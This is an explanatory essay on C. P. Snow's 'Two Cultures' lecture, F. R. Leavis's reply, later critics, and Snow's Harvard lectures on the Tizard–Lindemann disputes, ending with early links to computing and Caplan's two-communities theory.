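# C. P. Snow's "The Two Cultures" and the gap between AI researchers and policymakers

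## What did C. P. Snow argue in 1959?

In *The Two Cultures*, a lecture at the University of Cambridge, the British writer C. P. Snow (1959) argued that scientists and literary intellectuals had almost stopped talking to each other. He called the two groups "the two cultures" and argued that the split between them made Western countries worse at thinking and at running their affairs. The critic F. R. Leavis attacked the lecture in 1962, and Snow published a sequel in 1963. The phrase passed into everyday English, and people now apply it to other divisions, including the one between artificial intelligence (AI) researchers and policymakers.

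Snow had worked on both sides of the divide he described, as a scientist and as a novelist. He grew up in Leicester, where his father played the church organ and earned extra money as a clerk in a shoe factory. According to a biography by the American Physical Society (APS), he studied chemistry and physics, took a doctorate at Cambridge on the infrared spectra of simple molecules, and became a fellow of Christ's College in 1930. He and a colleague, Philip Bowden, then published an apparently new way to make vitamin A, but the paper contained a serious error. Snow, whose novels were starting to win praise, gave up science. In the Second World War he managed technical personnel for the Ministry of Labour, trained scientists for radar work, and advised on which British physicists should join the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. After the war he served as a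 civil service commissioner and continued writing *Strangers and Brothers*, a sequence of 11 novels, many of them about colleges and government offices.

Snow first published the idea in an article, also called *The Two Cultures*, which the magazine *New Statesman* ran on 6 October 1956 and put online in 2013. The article drew little response, but the lecture drew much more. Snow delivered it in the Senate House at Cambridge on 7 May 1959 as that year's Rede Lecture, an annual public event, as the historian Lisa Jardine (2012) recounts in *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*. The monthly *Encounter* printed it in June and July, and Cambridge University Press published it as a book. The lecture has four parts, and most later readers remember only the first.

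### The two cultures

Snow placed literary intellectuals, meaning writers and critics, at one pole, and took the poet T. S. Eliot as their representative. He placed scientists, above all physicists, at the other, represented by Ernest Rutherford. He said each side had a distorted picture of the other. Writers thought scientists brash and shallowly optimistic. Scientists thought writers lacked foresight and cared little about other people, and one asked Snow whether the influence of Yeats, Pound and Wyndham Lewis hadn't brought Auschwitz nearer. Snow conceded much of that charge, though he thought it unfair to judge all writers by the years 1914 to 1930. He defended the scientists' optimism outright, arguing that they know as well as anyone that each person dies alone, but see no reason to treat other people's hunger and early death as inevitable too.

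Snow chose the word "culture" deliberately and used it partly as an anthropologist would, for attitudes, standards and habits that people share without thinking about them. He said that the conservative J. J. Thomson and the radical Patrick Blackett responded alike, as did the Christian Arthur Compton and the materialist J. D. Bernal. All four worked in physics, so they are a narrow sample of scientists. Snow found a wider spread of attitudes among literary intellectuals, but he said that none of them understood any science. In his view, their incomprehension gave an unscientific flavour to what he called the traditional culture, the wider class of people with a literary education. He said this class "manages the western world".

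Snow gave very little support for that last step, from a complaint about dinner conversation to a theory of government. He pointed out that sixty years earlier one prime minister, Lord Salisbury, could keep his own laboratory, and another, Arthur Balfour, took a serious interest in science. He thought this hardly conceivable by 1959, but gave no figures on what ministers or senior officials had studied. In a note he even granted that England's rulers were so few and so close-knit that scientists and non-scientists knew each other personally more easily there than in most countries. His view had also shifted. In his 1956 article he described the traditional culture as "behaving like a state whose power is rapidly declining", but by 1959 he thought its power had scarcely diminished.

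Snow had more evidence for the ignorance itself, though it was uneven. For the scientists, he relied on his years as a recruiter. Britain had about 50,000 working scientists and 80,000 engineers or applied scientists, and he and his colleagues had interviewed between 30,000 and 40,000 of them, or roughly a quarter. The interviews gave them some idea of what the candidates read. Most read almost no novels, history, poetry or plays, and many found Dickens forbiddingly difficult. A few of the very best had read everything that literary people talk about.

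Snow's sample was enormous, but his survey had obvious weaknesses. Most of the people interviewed were under forty, and they were talking to officials who were assessing them, a poor setting for speaking frankly about books. Snow reported no standard questions or tallies. He also had no comparison group, such as lawyers or bank managers, so readers can't tell how much of the indifference to literature was particular to science and how much was common to the British middle class in general.

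To illustrate the literary side's ignorance of science, Snow described gatherings where educated people were laughing at the illiteracy of scientists. He had asked how many of them could describe the Second Law of Thermodynamics, and nobody could. (The law states that the entropy of an isolated system, loosely its disorder, never decreases, which is why heat doesn't flow by itself from a cold body to a hot one.) Snow considered the question about the same as asking whether someone had read a work of Shakespeare's. The APS biography says he asked it "invariably", but his own words are "once or twice". He also offered a guess that no more than one in ten of the highly educated could say what mass or acceleration means. Jardine notes that he came to regret choosing the Second Law, and by 1963 preferred molecular biology as the thing everyone should know.

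The story probably shows that some clever people in London and Cambridge knew no physics and weren't ashamed of it, but not how common they were, let alone whether they were the ones making decisions.

Snow blamed schooling for the divide. English children specialised earlier than children anywhere else, and schoolmasters told him this was because the Oxford and Cambridge scholarship examinations required it. He could think of only one occasion in English history when reformers had changed such a system. Around 1909, Cambridge stopped ranking its mathematics students in order of merit after G. H. Hardy and other young mathematicians complained that the competition for rank had killed serious mathematics in England for a century.

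### Intellectuals as "natural Luddites"

Snow called Western intellectuals, especially literary ones, Luddites, after the English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s. He thought these intellectuals had never tried to understand the industrial revolution, let alone accept it. The traditional culture grew rich on industry, but it sent its young men to administer the Indian Empire and left manufacturing to "cranks and clever workmen". Germany had begun teaching applied science in universities by the 1830s and 1840s, and Germans such as Ludwig Mond then came to England, met no competition and made fortunes.

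Snow said that writers had reacted to industrialisation with disgust. He dismissed the protests of Ruskin, William Morris, Thoreau, Emerson and D. H. Lawrence as little more than "screams of horror", and thought that only one writer of world class, the elderly Ibsen, had understood what was happening. He made a moral argument for industry, which he said had brought food, health and literacy to the very poor when nothing else could have. People could choose to live without it, but they had no right to make that choice for others. Wherever the poor could choose, they had left the land for the factories as fast as the factories would take them. He recalled his grandfather, who left school at ten and ended as maintenance foreman in a tram depot, but still felt he had done far better than his own grandfather, probably a farm labourer who couldn't read.

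Snow made this historical case through examples. He recommended Eric Ashby's *Technology and the Academics* as the best and almost the only book on the subject. His account also doesn't fully fit his own two-cultures scheme, since he admitted that the pure scientists of the nineteenth century had paid little more attention to industry than anyone else.

### The scientific revolution

Snow used "scientific revolution" to mean the change that came when firms began to apply real science to industry, in place of the hit-and-miss ideas of inventors. Historians usually use the term for the age of Galileo and Newton. Snow dated his revolution from the first industrial use of atomic particles, no more than thirty or forty years before he spoke, and identified it with electronics, atomic energy and automation. He thought educated people knew even less about this change than about pure physics. He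 once asked people at a literary party what a machine tool was, and "they looked shifty".

He then compared how Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union were preparing for the change. In a note he gave the number of scientists and engineers graduating each year in each country. In the text he said that, per head of population, the United States was training one and a half for every one in Britain, and the Soviet Union two and a half. He didn't show the calculation, but it is easy to redo with population figures for 1959. Britain had 52.0 million people, according to *Population for United Kingdom*, a data series on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED site. The United States had 177.8 million, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Statistical Abstract of the United States* (2003), and the Soviet census of that year counted 208.8 million people.

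| Country | Science and engineering graduates a year | Population in 1959 | Graduates per million people | Ratio to UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 13,000 | 52.0 million | 250 | 1 |
| United States | 65,000 | 177.8 million | 366 | 1.5 |
| Soviet Union | 130,000 | 208.8 million | 623 | 2.5 |

So the arithmetic is right if the graduate figures are, but Snow named no source for them. He concluded that "someone is wrong," though it is less clear who. The Soviet lead came mostly from engineers, and Snow said the Russians trained only slightly more pure scientists than the Americans. He thought they were training somewhat too many engineers, and many of them took degrees in a single branch such as diesel engines. A British graduate was also a year or so ahead of an American one of the same age. The ratio is decent evidence that Britain produced few technical people, but it does not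 show whether the rest of the country could understand them.

That second problem comes up in his list of what a country needs. He wanted as many first-rate scientists as it could find, a much larger body of professionals to do supporting research and design, and many thousands of people with a year or two less training, some of whom would take on major responsibilities. Finally, he wanted politicians, administrators and the whole community to know "enough science to have a sense of what the scientists are talking about".

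Snow's standard was modest. A minister who met it could follow a briefing and recognise roughly what kind of claim an adviser was making. Snow wasn't asking for ministers who could do research, or for scientists to run the ministries. But he left the standard vague. He set no syllabus, and he didn't say how much physics would help a minister dealing with a problem in chemistry or medicine. He also didn't name any government decision that had gone wrong because the people in charge couldn't follow the science. He took up that subject the next year, in lectures at Harvard.

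### The rich and the poor

Snow said the main issue of the scientific revolution was the gap between industrial countries and the rest, and his first audience seems to have understood him that way. A report in *The Times*, which Jardine reprints, headlined his plan to avert "three menaces facing mankind" (nuclear war, overpopulation and this gap). The report gave one sentence to the split between scientists and literary intellectuals.

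Snow reasoned that poor countries had seen Russia industrialise in about forty years and China set out to do it in not much more than half that time, so they would no longer wait for centuries. Technology is fairly easy to learn, he said, and no people is worse at learning it than any other, so the whole world could industrialise within fifty years. This would take capital on a scale that only governments could supply, a huge programme of education, and engineers willing to spend ten years working in another country. India alone might need 10,000 to 20,000 of them from Britain and the United States, which didn't have them to spare. If the West held back, he argued, the Communist countries would provide the help instead.

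Snow linked such a change to the two cultures by arguing that a ruling class with no feel for science couldn't grasp how fast it could come or how fast it had to. He was too confident himself when he declared that the gap between rich and poor would not survive to the year 2000, which it did. But he admitted that he could see no way to get a parliamentary country to agree to his plan.

### How far Snow meant it

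Snow raised some of the best objections to his argument in the lecture itself. He warned that the number two is "a very dangerous number" and that people should distrust any attempt to divide things into two. Friends such as the historians J. H. Plumb and Alan Bullock had told him that there were at least three cultures and that they refused to be grouped with the literary intellectuals. He respected the point but kept his division into two cultures, intending it as more than a striking metaphor and "a good deal less than a cultural map".

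He also reported a serious split inside science. Biologists often had only a hazy idea of modern physics. Pure scientists and engineers "often totally misunderstand each other". Pure scientists leaned left more than any other profession, while engineers were almost all conservative. As a young researcher in Cambridge, Snow himself had looked down on applied science as work for second-rate minds. By his own figures, engineers and applied scientists made up three-fifths of the scientific culture, so the split is a large exception to his claim that scientists "respond alike".

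Snow presented his diagnosis as a single thing. It contains at least five claims, and any of them could hold while the others fail.

1. **Each group shares attitudes that cut across politics and class.** Snow asserted this firmly of scientists and only loosely of literary intellectuals.
2. **Each group is ignorant of the other's work.** A survey could settle this one, if it put comparable questions to both sides.
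3. **The traditional culture governs.** The test is who holds office and what they studied, and also whose advice they take.
4. **Its ignorance of science harms public decisions.** To establish this, someone has to find a bad decision and show that the people who made it would have chosen differently had they understood more.
5. **Education is the main remedy.** Snow called a rethinking of education the only way out of the cultural split. For the larger problem of world poverty he claimed less: education "isn't the total solution", though the West couldn't begin without it.

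## What did F. R. Leavis and later critics object to?

F. R. Leavis taught English at Downing College, Cambridge, and had argued for thirty years that English should be the central subject of a university. He replied to Snow on 28 February 1962 in the college's annual Richmond Lecture, titled *Two Cultures? The Significance of C. P. Snow*. *Revisiting the Two Cultures Debate Sixty Years On* (Brown, 2026) quotes the novelist Howard Jacobson, then one of Leavis's students, who remembered Cambridge dignitaries gathering their robes and walking out one by one while he and his friends counted them.

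Leavis had kept reporters out of the lecture, according to Prospect's *Two cultures at forty* (2002), but he disliked the garbled versions that circulated and gave the text to the weekly *Spectator*. The magazine asked Snow whether he would sue for libel, and printed the lecture on 9 March after he said he wouldn't. A book version followed in October, with an essay on Snow by the biochemist Michael Yudkin, according to Collini's *A note on the text* (2013).

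### The abuse

Leavis called Snow "intellectually as undistinguished as it is possible to be" and said that as a novelist "he doesn't exist". He wondered where he had heard that an "electronic brain called Charlie" composed Snow's novels from chapter headings. John Mullan, in the *London Review of Books* essay *As if life depended on it*, quotes a later lecture in which Leavis again brought up computers, complaining of a world of "mass democracy, statistical truths and computers that can write poems".

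*The Spectator* printed more than thirty angry letters over the next few weeks, most of them supporting Snow, as Kimball (1994) recounts in *"The two cultures" today*, an essay that favours Leavis. Many of the writers objected only to Leavis's manners.

Leavis's insults have some bearing on the argument because so much of Snow's evidence was his own testimony. Snow claimed to know both cultures, and Leavis denied it. The physicist J. D. Bernal, whom Snow had used as an example in the lecture, wrote in to defend him. Bernal had worked with Snow at Cambridge in 1932 and remembered a brilliant physical chemist who left research by a "most deliberate and voluntary choice". That account is more favourable than the APS biography, which places the failed vitamin A paper just before Snow's departure. Bernal was more convincing about Snow's war work, which he thought had got the best out of Britain's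 scientists. But his defence doesn't make Snow's party anecdotes any more representative.

### One culture or two

Leavis objected first to the word "culture" in the plural. He used it as the Victorian critic Matthew Arnold had, for the best that people have thought and said, and in that sense there can be only one. Scientists share habits and standards, but Leavis wouldn't call these a culture because they don't help anyone decide how to live. For the same reason, he rejected Snow's comparison between knowing the Second Law of Thermodynamics and reading Shakespeare, saying that "equations between orders so disparate are meaningless."

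Arnold had already had much the same argument with the biologist T. H. Huxley. In 1880 Huxley attacked classical education for leaving out science. Arnold answered him in 1882, in the same lecture series and building that Snow later used. He agreed that education should include science, but he thought people would still need literature to connect scientific results with "our need for conduct, our need for beauty". Leavis's position was close to Arnold's, but he argued it less politely.

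The best reply came from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin (1962), in a letter to *The Spectator*. He granted that ignorance of a scientific concept differs in kind from ignorance of a novelist, but thought it still meaningful to ask which is more serious. He considered not knowing what Galileo and Darwin had meant for human understanding as grave a defect as not knowing the ideas of D. H. Lawrence and Joseph Conrad. He also pointed out that Leavis treated science, technology and material comfort as if they were one thing. Toulmin seems right on both points, though Snow had made a similar mistake. The philosopher Richard Wollheim (1962), in *London Letter*, found a "systematic confusion" of science and technology throughout Snow's Rede Lecture.

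Much of this dispute is over the definition of "culture", and Snow had a right to his own. In 1963 he explained that he had meant both the development of the mind and the shared behaviour that anthropologists study. But the anthropological sense only works if the members of each group think alike, and his critics had a better case on that point. *The Spectator*'s editorial accepted his plea for wider knowledge but disputed that people in one culture respond alike. Yudkin suspected that Snow cared more about the number two than about the term "culture". Nigel Spivey, in *The Spectator* (1993), looked back through the letters and found the quarrels inside English departments fiercer than any split between arts and sciences.

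These criticisms badly weaken Snow's claim that the members of each group share attitudes, at least on the literary side, but they barely affect his claim that the groups are ignorant of each other's work. Leavis never argued that literary people knew any physics, and Toulmin and Bernal both took Leavis's lecture as an example of the ignorance Snow had described.

### Which literary people?

Leavis also thought Snow had chosen the wrong people to represent literary culture. Snow generalized from a handful of famous writers to "literary intellectuals", and then to the whole educated class. In Leavis's view, the people Snow had actually met were fashionable London reviewers and journalists who knew as little about literature as they did about science. He argued that great novelists had followed industrial change closely and were the best social historians of its effects on people's lives.

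Toulmin wrote his letter against Leavis, but it supports him on this point. To show how narrow Leavis's tastes were, Toulmin named Milton and Donne, who followed the new astronomy, as well as Wordsworth, Tennyson and Hardy. If those writers took an interest in nature and science, then the indifference to science that Snow described was a feature of a particular set of people in the 1950s, not of literature in general.

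This weakens Snow's claim that the traditional culture governs. If the guests who couldn't state the Second Law were book reviewers, their ignorance doesn't show that cabinet ministers or Treasury officials were ignorant too. Leavis offered no evidence about ministers either. He attacked the BBC, the British Council and the Sunday papers, which could make a novelist famous but didn't govern the country.

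### What people live for

Snow had acknowledged the tragedy of each person's death but set against it a social hope that people could end want, and he called the benefits "jam". Leavis asked where this social hope could be located if not in individuals. Snow evidently didn't think that jam answered the question of his own life, so he had no right to suppose that it did for an Indian peasant. Leavis insisted that individual lives "cannot be aggregated", a remark that Prospect, reviewing the 2013 edition of his lecture, thought would still resonate. Rising living standards therefore leave open Leavis's question, "What, ultimately, do men live by?"

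As Kimball points out, Leavis accepted that hygiene and higher wages mattered and had no wish to reverse the advance of technology. He objected to Snow's habit of treating anyone with a further worry as a Luddite. He had a point there, but Snow could accept the rest of the argument without giving up much of his own, since someone can think that clean water doesn't give life a meaning and still think that a village without it should get it first.

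Leavis then weakened his case by asking whether anyone would rank people in modern societies as "more fully human, or more alive" than Bushmen or Indian peasants. The historian J. H. Plumb replied in *The Spectator* (1962) that most historians, anthropologists and economists would, as would anyone else who saw no hidden virtue in dirt, disease and early death. Leavis had also dismissed Snow's claim that the poor left the land for the factories as mere assertion, but Plumb called it "a simple historical fact", supported by thirty years of research.

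Plumb was hardly neutral, since he was one of the friends who had told Snow there were at least three cultures, and his letter named no studies. Even if he was right about the migration, it shows only that people preferred factory wages to what the countryside offered them at the time, which may have been very little. They may not have thought the new life was good. Still, the migration counts heavily against anyone who would have kept them on the land for their own good, and Leavis's question about the Bushman doesn't answer this objection.

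Snow's forecast that the gap between rich and poor countries would close by 2000 proved wrong, independently of Leavis's objections. Brown attributes the error to Snow's neglect of politics and culture, and adds that he left out the environment completely. Snow's view that a poor country can learn industrial technology quickly has held up better, as China's rise shows. His mistake was to conclude that the gap would end because it was intolerable. His claims about the two cultures do not depend on the 2000 date, but the failed forecast is slight evidence against his claim that scientists "have the future in their bones".

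### Language and judgement

Snow had called the scientific picture of the physical world the "most beautiful and wonderful collective work of the mind of man". Leavis answered that there was "a more basic work of the mind of man", which was the human world, including language. Scientists need shared meanings before they can frame a question or report a result. People make those meanings together by speaking and writing, so no one person invents them and they can't be pointed to in a laboratory. Leavis believed that literature does this most fully, so he concluded that an English school should stand at the centre of the university. Waugh (2009), in a review of a history of the controversy, takes Leavis to mean a kind of knowledge that people have before they can state any facts, and on which science finally rests.

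The starting point of this argument is hard to deny, but the conclusion needs much more support. Ordinary conversation, law and history also keep meanings alive. Toulmin added that natural science is a collaborative, creative and worldwide process too. The argument also doesn't answer Snow's political complaint, since a minister can have a fine command of English and still not understand what a physicist is telling him.

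Leavis's last argument comes closer to that complaint. He expected technology to change life so fast, and to force such unfamiliar decisions, that people would need to be "in full intelligent possession" of their humanity. Science can show how to do something, but people still have to decide whether to do it. Despite his scorn, Bernal partly agreed. He wrote that scientists' work had created the threat of universal destruction, but that most scientists had too narrow an education to see what they could do about it, and he hoped humanists would help.

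Brown criticizes more harshly Snow's belief that science trains people in decency. Snow had repeated the charge that certain writers brought Auschwitz nearer, but overlooked the chemists, engineers and doctors whose collaboration the camp required.

These objections undermine Snow's remedy only if he meant that more science teaching would be enough. Leavis accepted that better science teaching would be good. Both men assumed that the right education leads to wiser public decisions, but neither gave an example of a decision it had improved.

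### Trilling's verdict and Snow's "Second Look"

The American critic Lionel Trilling reviewed the quarrel in the magazine *Commentary* in June 1962. He agreed with much of what Leavis said, but called his tone "a bad tone, an impermissible tone". According to *The New York Review of Books*, he also faulted Snow for his bias towards science and for a blunder about the Victorian writers. Trilling thought Snow wanted literature to follow science, when writers ought to be free to oppose it.

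Trilling was equally critical of Leavis's faith in English departments. "No, the world will not be saved by teaching English at universities," he wrote, in a passage that the blog essay *Bridging the Two Cultures of C.P Snow* (2009) quotes. He distrusted the habit of judging a whole civilisation's health by each bad novel or careless argument. Leavis did this openly when he called Snow a "portent", and Snow did something similar when he inferred the decline of the West from a silence at a party. Trilling preferred an older ideal of mind, according to which people should think beyond the interests of their own group.

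Wollheim asked the more practical question of what the divide between the cultures threatened. He found three possible answers in the Rede Lecture (civilisation, material progress and the West's cause in the Cold War) and complained that Snow never chose one or explained how they were connected. Of all the objections made in 1962, this one most weakens Snow's claim that ignorance of science harms public decisions, because nobody can test for a harm that Snow didn't specify.

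Leavis's attack wounded Snow deeply, according to Jardine, and he made no public reply until "The Two Cultures: A Second Look", which the *Times Literary Supplement* published on 25 October 1963. In it he said he wished he had called the original lecture "The Rich and the Poor". He also explained more fully his hope that scientists on both sides of the Cold War could help end it by working together. His main concession was that a third culture of social scientists and social historians might in time stand between the other two.

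Stefan Collini, who edited both lectures, called this "a rather feeble attempt to remedy an obvious omission". The historian Guy Ortolano, who worked through Snow's letters, argues in *Human Science or a Human Face?* (2004) that it was a deliberate attempt to enlist the social sciences on Snow's side. One of Snow's contacts was the Cambridge historian Peter Laslett, who had asked for Snow's help in May 1963. Laslett's work was not quite what Snow had hoped for. When Snow read a chapter of Laslett's book on England before industry, he objected to a phrase about a life spent among "loved familiar faces" because he thought it prejudged what people had felt. The book was published in 1965 as *The World We Have Lost*.

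By adding a third culture, Snow gave up the neat division into two, which Plumb and others had pressed him on before he gave the lecture. He still believed that non-scientists needed to know some science, but he still hadn't said how much. *The Spectator*'s *Cults not Cultures* proposed that an educated person should fully understand at least one scientific law or one branch of science, and know how scientists test their hypotheses. It said that this mattered more than a stock of scientific facts, and that a general science course wouldn't provide it.

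### The historians' case

In *Warfare State* (2005), David Edgerton checked whether people without scientific training ran Britain, which none of the critics in 1962 had done. He concluded that the British state employed far more scientific expertise than Snow allowed, much of it on weapons. He had earlier given a lecture called "C. P. Snow as Anti-historian of British Science". By this he meant that the familiar complaint about a country run by arts graduates had left the state's own experts out of its history.

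Snow's career fits Edgerton's account better than it fits his own lecture. He had spent years recruiting scientists for the state, and a government that recruits scientists for years is not indifferent to science. It may still keep them in junior posts and leave final decisions to people who can't understand their advice, and we can't tell whether it does by counting the scientists it employs. Edgerton's work therefore rules out Snow's broad claim that the traditional culture governs. The narrower claim that this culture makes the final decisions has to be tested with evidence from particular cases.

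Ortolano went further in *The Two Cultures Controversy* (2009), the book that Waugh was reviewing. He argues that the quarrel was "an ideological conflict between competing visions of Britain's past, present and future" rather than a dispute between science and literature. Both men were liberals who believed in promotion by merit. Snow was a technocratic liberal who trusted experts and growth, while Leavis was a radical liberal who thought that industrial society was destroying something it couldn't replace. Ortolano accepts that the dispute belongs to a tradition going back to Huxley and Arnold, but he doesn't think such a familiar topic can explain the ferocity of 1962. He doesn't think a personal grudge can explain it either, since the two had lived peaceably in and around Cambridge for over thirty years and both denied any earlier enmity.

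The sides people took in 1962 give Ortolano some support. Plumb, a historian, and Toulmin, a philosopher, both defended Snow, while the scientist Yudkin's criticism of Snow appeared in Leavis's own book. Waugh nevertheless thinks Ortolano overstates his case. She points out that Collini had already put the quarrel in its political setting in 1993, and that a discipline is never free of politics. Leavis's hopes for England, for example, depended on his idea of what reading literature does to people. She also finds it odd that Ortolano's book about the two lectures doesn't examine the language of either.

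Their disagreement matters for anyone who wants to apply Snow's phrase to other disputes. Ortolano wants to retire "two cultures" as a tool of analysis because it imposes "categories born of a unique historical moment" on quarrels in which the sides may have split for other reasons. Waugh doubts that anyone can retire it, because every major discussion of the arts and sciences since 1959 has had to take some position on the phrase.

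## How did the phrase come to be applied to AI researchers and policymakers?

Snow himself took the first step by applying his argument to government. In 1960 he gave the Godkin Lectures at Harvard over three evenings, and he published them the next year as *Science and Government*. Jardine considers them better thought out than the Rede Lecture and much more specific. Leavis never mentioned them, and later accounts of the quarrel often leave them out. But they are closer to present-day complaints about AI policy than anything Snow said in 1959, because they are about advisers and ministers rather than literary intellectuals.

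### Two scientists and a prime minister

Snow began with what he called the cardinal choices, the decisions that settle "in the crudest sense whether we live or die". He said a handful of men make them in secret, and that these men "cannot have a first-hand knowledge of what those choices depend upon". His examples included the British and American decisions to work on an atomic bomb, the decision to use it in 1945, and the later decisions about hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles. He thought governments made many choices about public health in much the same way. In *Godkin Lecture Series at Harvard University; Lecture #1* (1960), a recording of the first evening, Snow said that Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union made these choices in effectively the same way despite their different constitutions.

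Snow called this closed politics, meaning that the losing side cannot appeal to a wider group, such as a parliament or an electorate. He admitted that he knew nobody with the right answers to the problem, so he told a story. He told it well enough that a faculty member asked, "do you think the butler did it?" when Snow broke off on the first night, according to the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson.

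The story is about Henry Tizard, a chemist, and Frederick Lindemann, a physicist who later became Lord Cherwell. They met as students in Berlin in 1908 and became friends, although Tizard refused to share rooms with Lindemann, or to box with him again after Lindemann lost a bout and became angry. Both tested aircraft with great courage in the First World War. Afterwards, both realised they would never be in the same class as Rutherford and gave up pure research. Tizard became a senior civil servant, trusted by his colleagues in Whitehall. Lindemann, who was rich, rose socially through the great houses of England and became a close friend of Winston Churchill.

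In the mid-1930s Tizard chaired a small committee on how science could help defend Britain from air attack. Radar then consisted of a few primitive experiments, and a decisive test was still months away. Two of the members, the physiologist A. V. Hill and the physicist Patrick Blackett, reasoned that either radar would work or Britain had no defence at all. The committee backed it and began preparing officers to use it. Churchill was out of office and attacking the government over rearmament. He then accepted a seat on a separate defence committee on condition that Lindemann joined Tizard's. Lindemann arrived in July 1935 and, in Snow's telling, within half an hour called the high priority given to radar "equivalent to treason". He preferred infra-red detection and aerial mines, according to the summary of Snow's *The Policy Clash* (1961), a broadcast of the second lecture. He lost the argument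 and later lost his place on the committee.

Snow softened this part in a 1962 postscript. He accepted that Lindemann may have seen the value of radar from the start, as The Harvard Crimson's *Snow's Appendix Answers Critics* reports. He still held that Lindemann had almost wrecked its development by giving first priority to his own gadgets.

When Churchill became prime minister in 1940, Tizard was the most senior scientific adviser employed by the government and Lindemann held no official post. Tizard resigned within three weeks. Snow attributed his defeat to "court politics", a form of closed politics in which one person exerts power through another who has a great deal of it. A 2013 Washington Times review of the lectures quotes Snow's memory of a man, normally tough and intelligent, who told him that the prime minister and "Prof." (Lindemann) had made up their minds and that nobody else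 was in a position to refuse them.

### The bombing figures

The two men clashed again in 1942. Lindemann wrote a paper on what British bombers could do to Germany over the following eighteen months. He proposed aiming at working-class houses, since middle-class houses had too much space around them and bombing them would be wasteful. He calculated that Britain could destroy half the houses in every German town with more than 50,000 people if it concentrated on making and using bombers.

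Tizard studied the statistics and concluded that the estimate was five times too high. According to Snow, everyone agreed that if Tizard was right, the offensive wasn't worth concentrating on and Britain would need another strategy. Lindemann's view prevailed, and some people called Tizard a defeatist. In his second lecture, Snow described the minority view as "not only defeated, but squashed", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Snow Continues Parable of Government Policy* (1960). The postwar survey of bomb damage found that Lindemann's estimate had been ten times too high, which would mean about one house in twenty rather than one in two.

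Blackett, who had sided with Tizard, estimated that about 500,000 Germans were killed and 160,000 British and American airmen were lost in the whole bombing offensive, while German war production went on rising. He wondered whether he and Tizard could have changed the decision if they had made people believe their "simple arithmetic". Jardine notes that historians still argue over which adviser was right about this and other matters, though she leans towards Snow's view.

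The Rede Lecture lacked an example of a bad decision that more scientific understanding might have prevented, and this is the closest Snow came to supplying one. It is a fairly strong case because two experts made rival forecasts at the time, someone later measured the result, and (if Snow's account is right) everybody knew in advance what the lower figure would imply. But it isn't a very good example of ignorance of *science*. Churchill could see without knowing any physics that two able men had given him numbers that differed by a factor of five, and that he needed to ask a third person to check them.

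Both advisers were scientists, so the split between the two cultures could explain why Churchill was unable to judge between them, but not why they disagreed. Snow's main lesson was the danger of one scientist having a minister's ear and no effective rival. He insisted in the postscript that this would be dangerous with even the wisest scientist in the world, and that "we must never tolerate a scientific overlord again". In 1959 he had worried that the people in charge listened too little to scientists, but the prime minister he described in 1960 listened far too much to one of them.

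### What Snow wanted, and what reviewers made of it

Snow wanted scientists at every level of government, so that ministers would hear from more than one of them and more of the people present could follow the reasoning. He also valued scientists for their foresight. In *The Lesson for Today* (1961), a broadcast of the third lecture, he called for a more open politics, less vulnerable to secret committees and weapons salesmen.

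The historian Geoffrey Barraclough, in The Spectator's *Salesmen in Power* (1961), admired the lectures but doubted that they illustrated a split between two cultures, since many non-scientists had questioned the bombing. He thought the Suez expedition of 1956 had failed in a similar way, by forcing a simple solution on a complicated situation, and that scientists spread through the government would have made no appreciable difference to it. Barraclough agreed with Snow that the bombing policy had won partly because its opponents had nothing equally simple to offer. He thought Lindemann's real gift was for putting a complicated proposal into a form that would sell, and that operators of this kind were appearing throughout modern politics, well outside science.

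Toulmin (1962), in *Scientist-Overlord*, accepted that the newer records confirmed Lindemann's poor judgement on high strategy, but he thought Snow had left out the most important character, Churchill. Lindemann's power rested on Churchill's trust, and no constitutional rule can stop a prime minister from confiding in a friend. Toulmin liked the idea of a scientific equivalent of the military general staff, which could present its collective advice more forcefully. But a prime minister can't be made to accept that advice, and sometimes shouldn't. The tragedy, he wrote, was less Lindemann's bad science than Churchill's bad judgement of it. He therefore returned to the remedy in the 1959 Rede Lecture, "We must educate our masters."

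Toulmin's argument is stronger than Snow's, at least on the diagnosis. But his remedy is slower, and it isn't obvious that a science course at school would have taught Churchill to doubt a friend.

The radar story also conflicts with Snow's preference for open politics. Tizard's committee worked in secret and chose well, while Lindemann joined it because Churchill was agitating in public. The sociologist Edward Shils found the same tension in Snow's novel *Corridors of Power*. In *The Charismatic Centre* (1964), Shils pointed out that the novel's admirable scientists all work in private, that their committee achieves nothing, and that the House of Commons defeats their policy with hardly any discussion of science. That year, Harold Wilson's new Labour government made Snow a junior minister at the Ministry of Technology. He resigned, disappointed, after little more than a year.

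### Scientists, cabinets and computers

People had complained about the distance between scientists and policymakers before Snow gave it a name. On 25 March 1945 Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to introduce the physicist Leo Szilard, who was working on the atomic bomb. Einstein explained that Szilard was worried about "the lack of adequate contact" between the scientists doing the work and the cabinet members responsible for policy. Roosevelt died before he could see Szilard. Jardine, who reprints the letter, believes that for Snow, President Truman's use of the bomb was the strongest possible argument for bridging the two cultures.

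A post about the letter in The New Atlantis, an American journal of technology and society, objects that Truman didn't have a humanistic education in place of a scientific one. Neither he nor Churchill had a university education. The letter partly supports this objection, since Szilard was worried about contact, not about anyone's education. Secrecy rules kept him from telling even Einstein about his work, and a president with a physics degree would still have needed someone to arrange a meeting.

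Snow's ideas reached people who worked with computers almost at once. In 1961 he lectured on "Scientists and Decision Making" at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in a series about management and computers. He repeated his worry about a few people making decisions in secret while others carried them out without fully understanding them. That May, the trade magazine Computers and Automation (1961) printed another of his talks, "The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science".

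The same issue carried a 1958 report by a committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computing. The committee argued that computer specialists could not hand their moral responsibilities to an employer. It quoted W. J. Pickering, the head of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, who warned that the decision to destroy an enemy nation would soon fall to "a radar set, a telephone circuit, an electronic computer". Pickering feared that no person would make the cardinal choices, which went further than Snow's fear that too few people would make them.

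### The two-communities theory

Social scientists described a similar problem outside nuclear weapons policy. They wanted to know why governments paid for so much research and then seemed to ignore it. In *The Two-Communities Theory and Knowledge Utilization*, Nathan Caplan (1979) set out the theory that researchers and officials live in separate worlds, with different values, rewards and languages. A researcher earns credit for a careful and original paper, perhaps years later, while an official needs a usable answer before a decision is due. Caplan drew on interviews with about 200 senior US federal officials.

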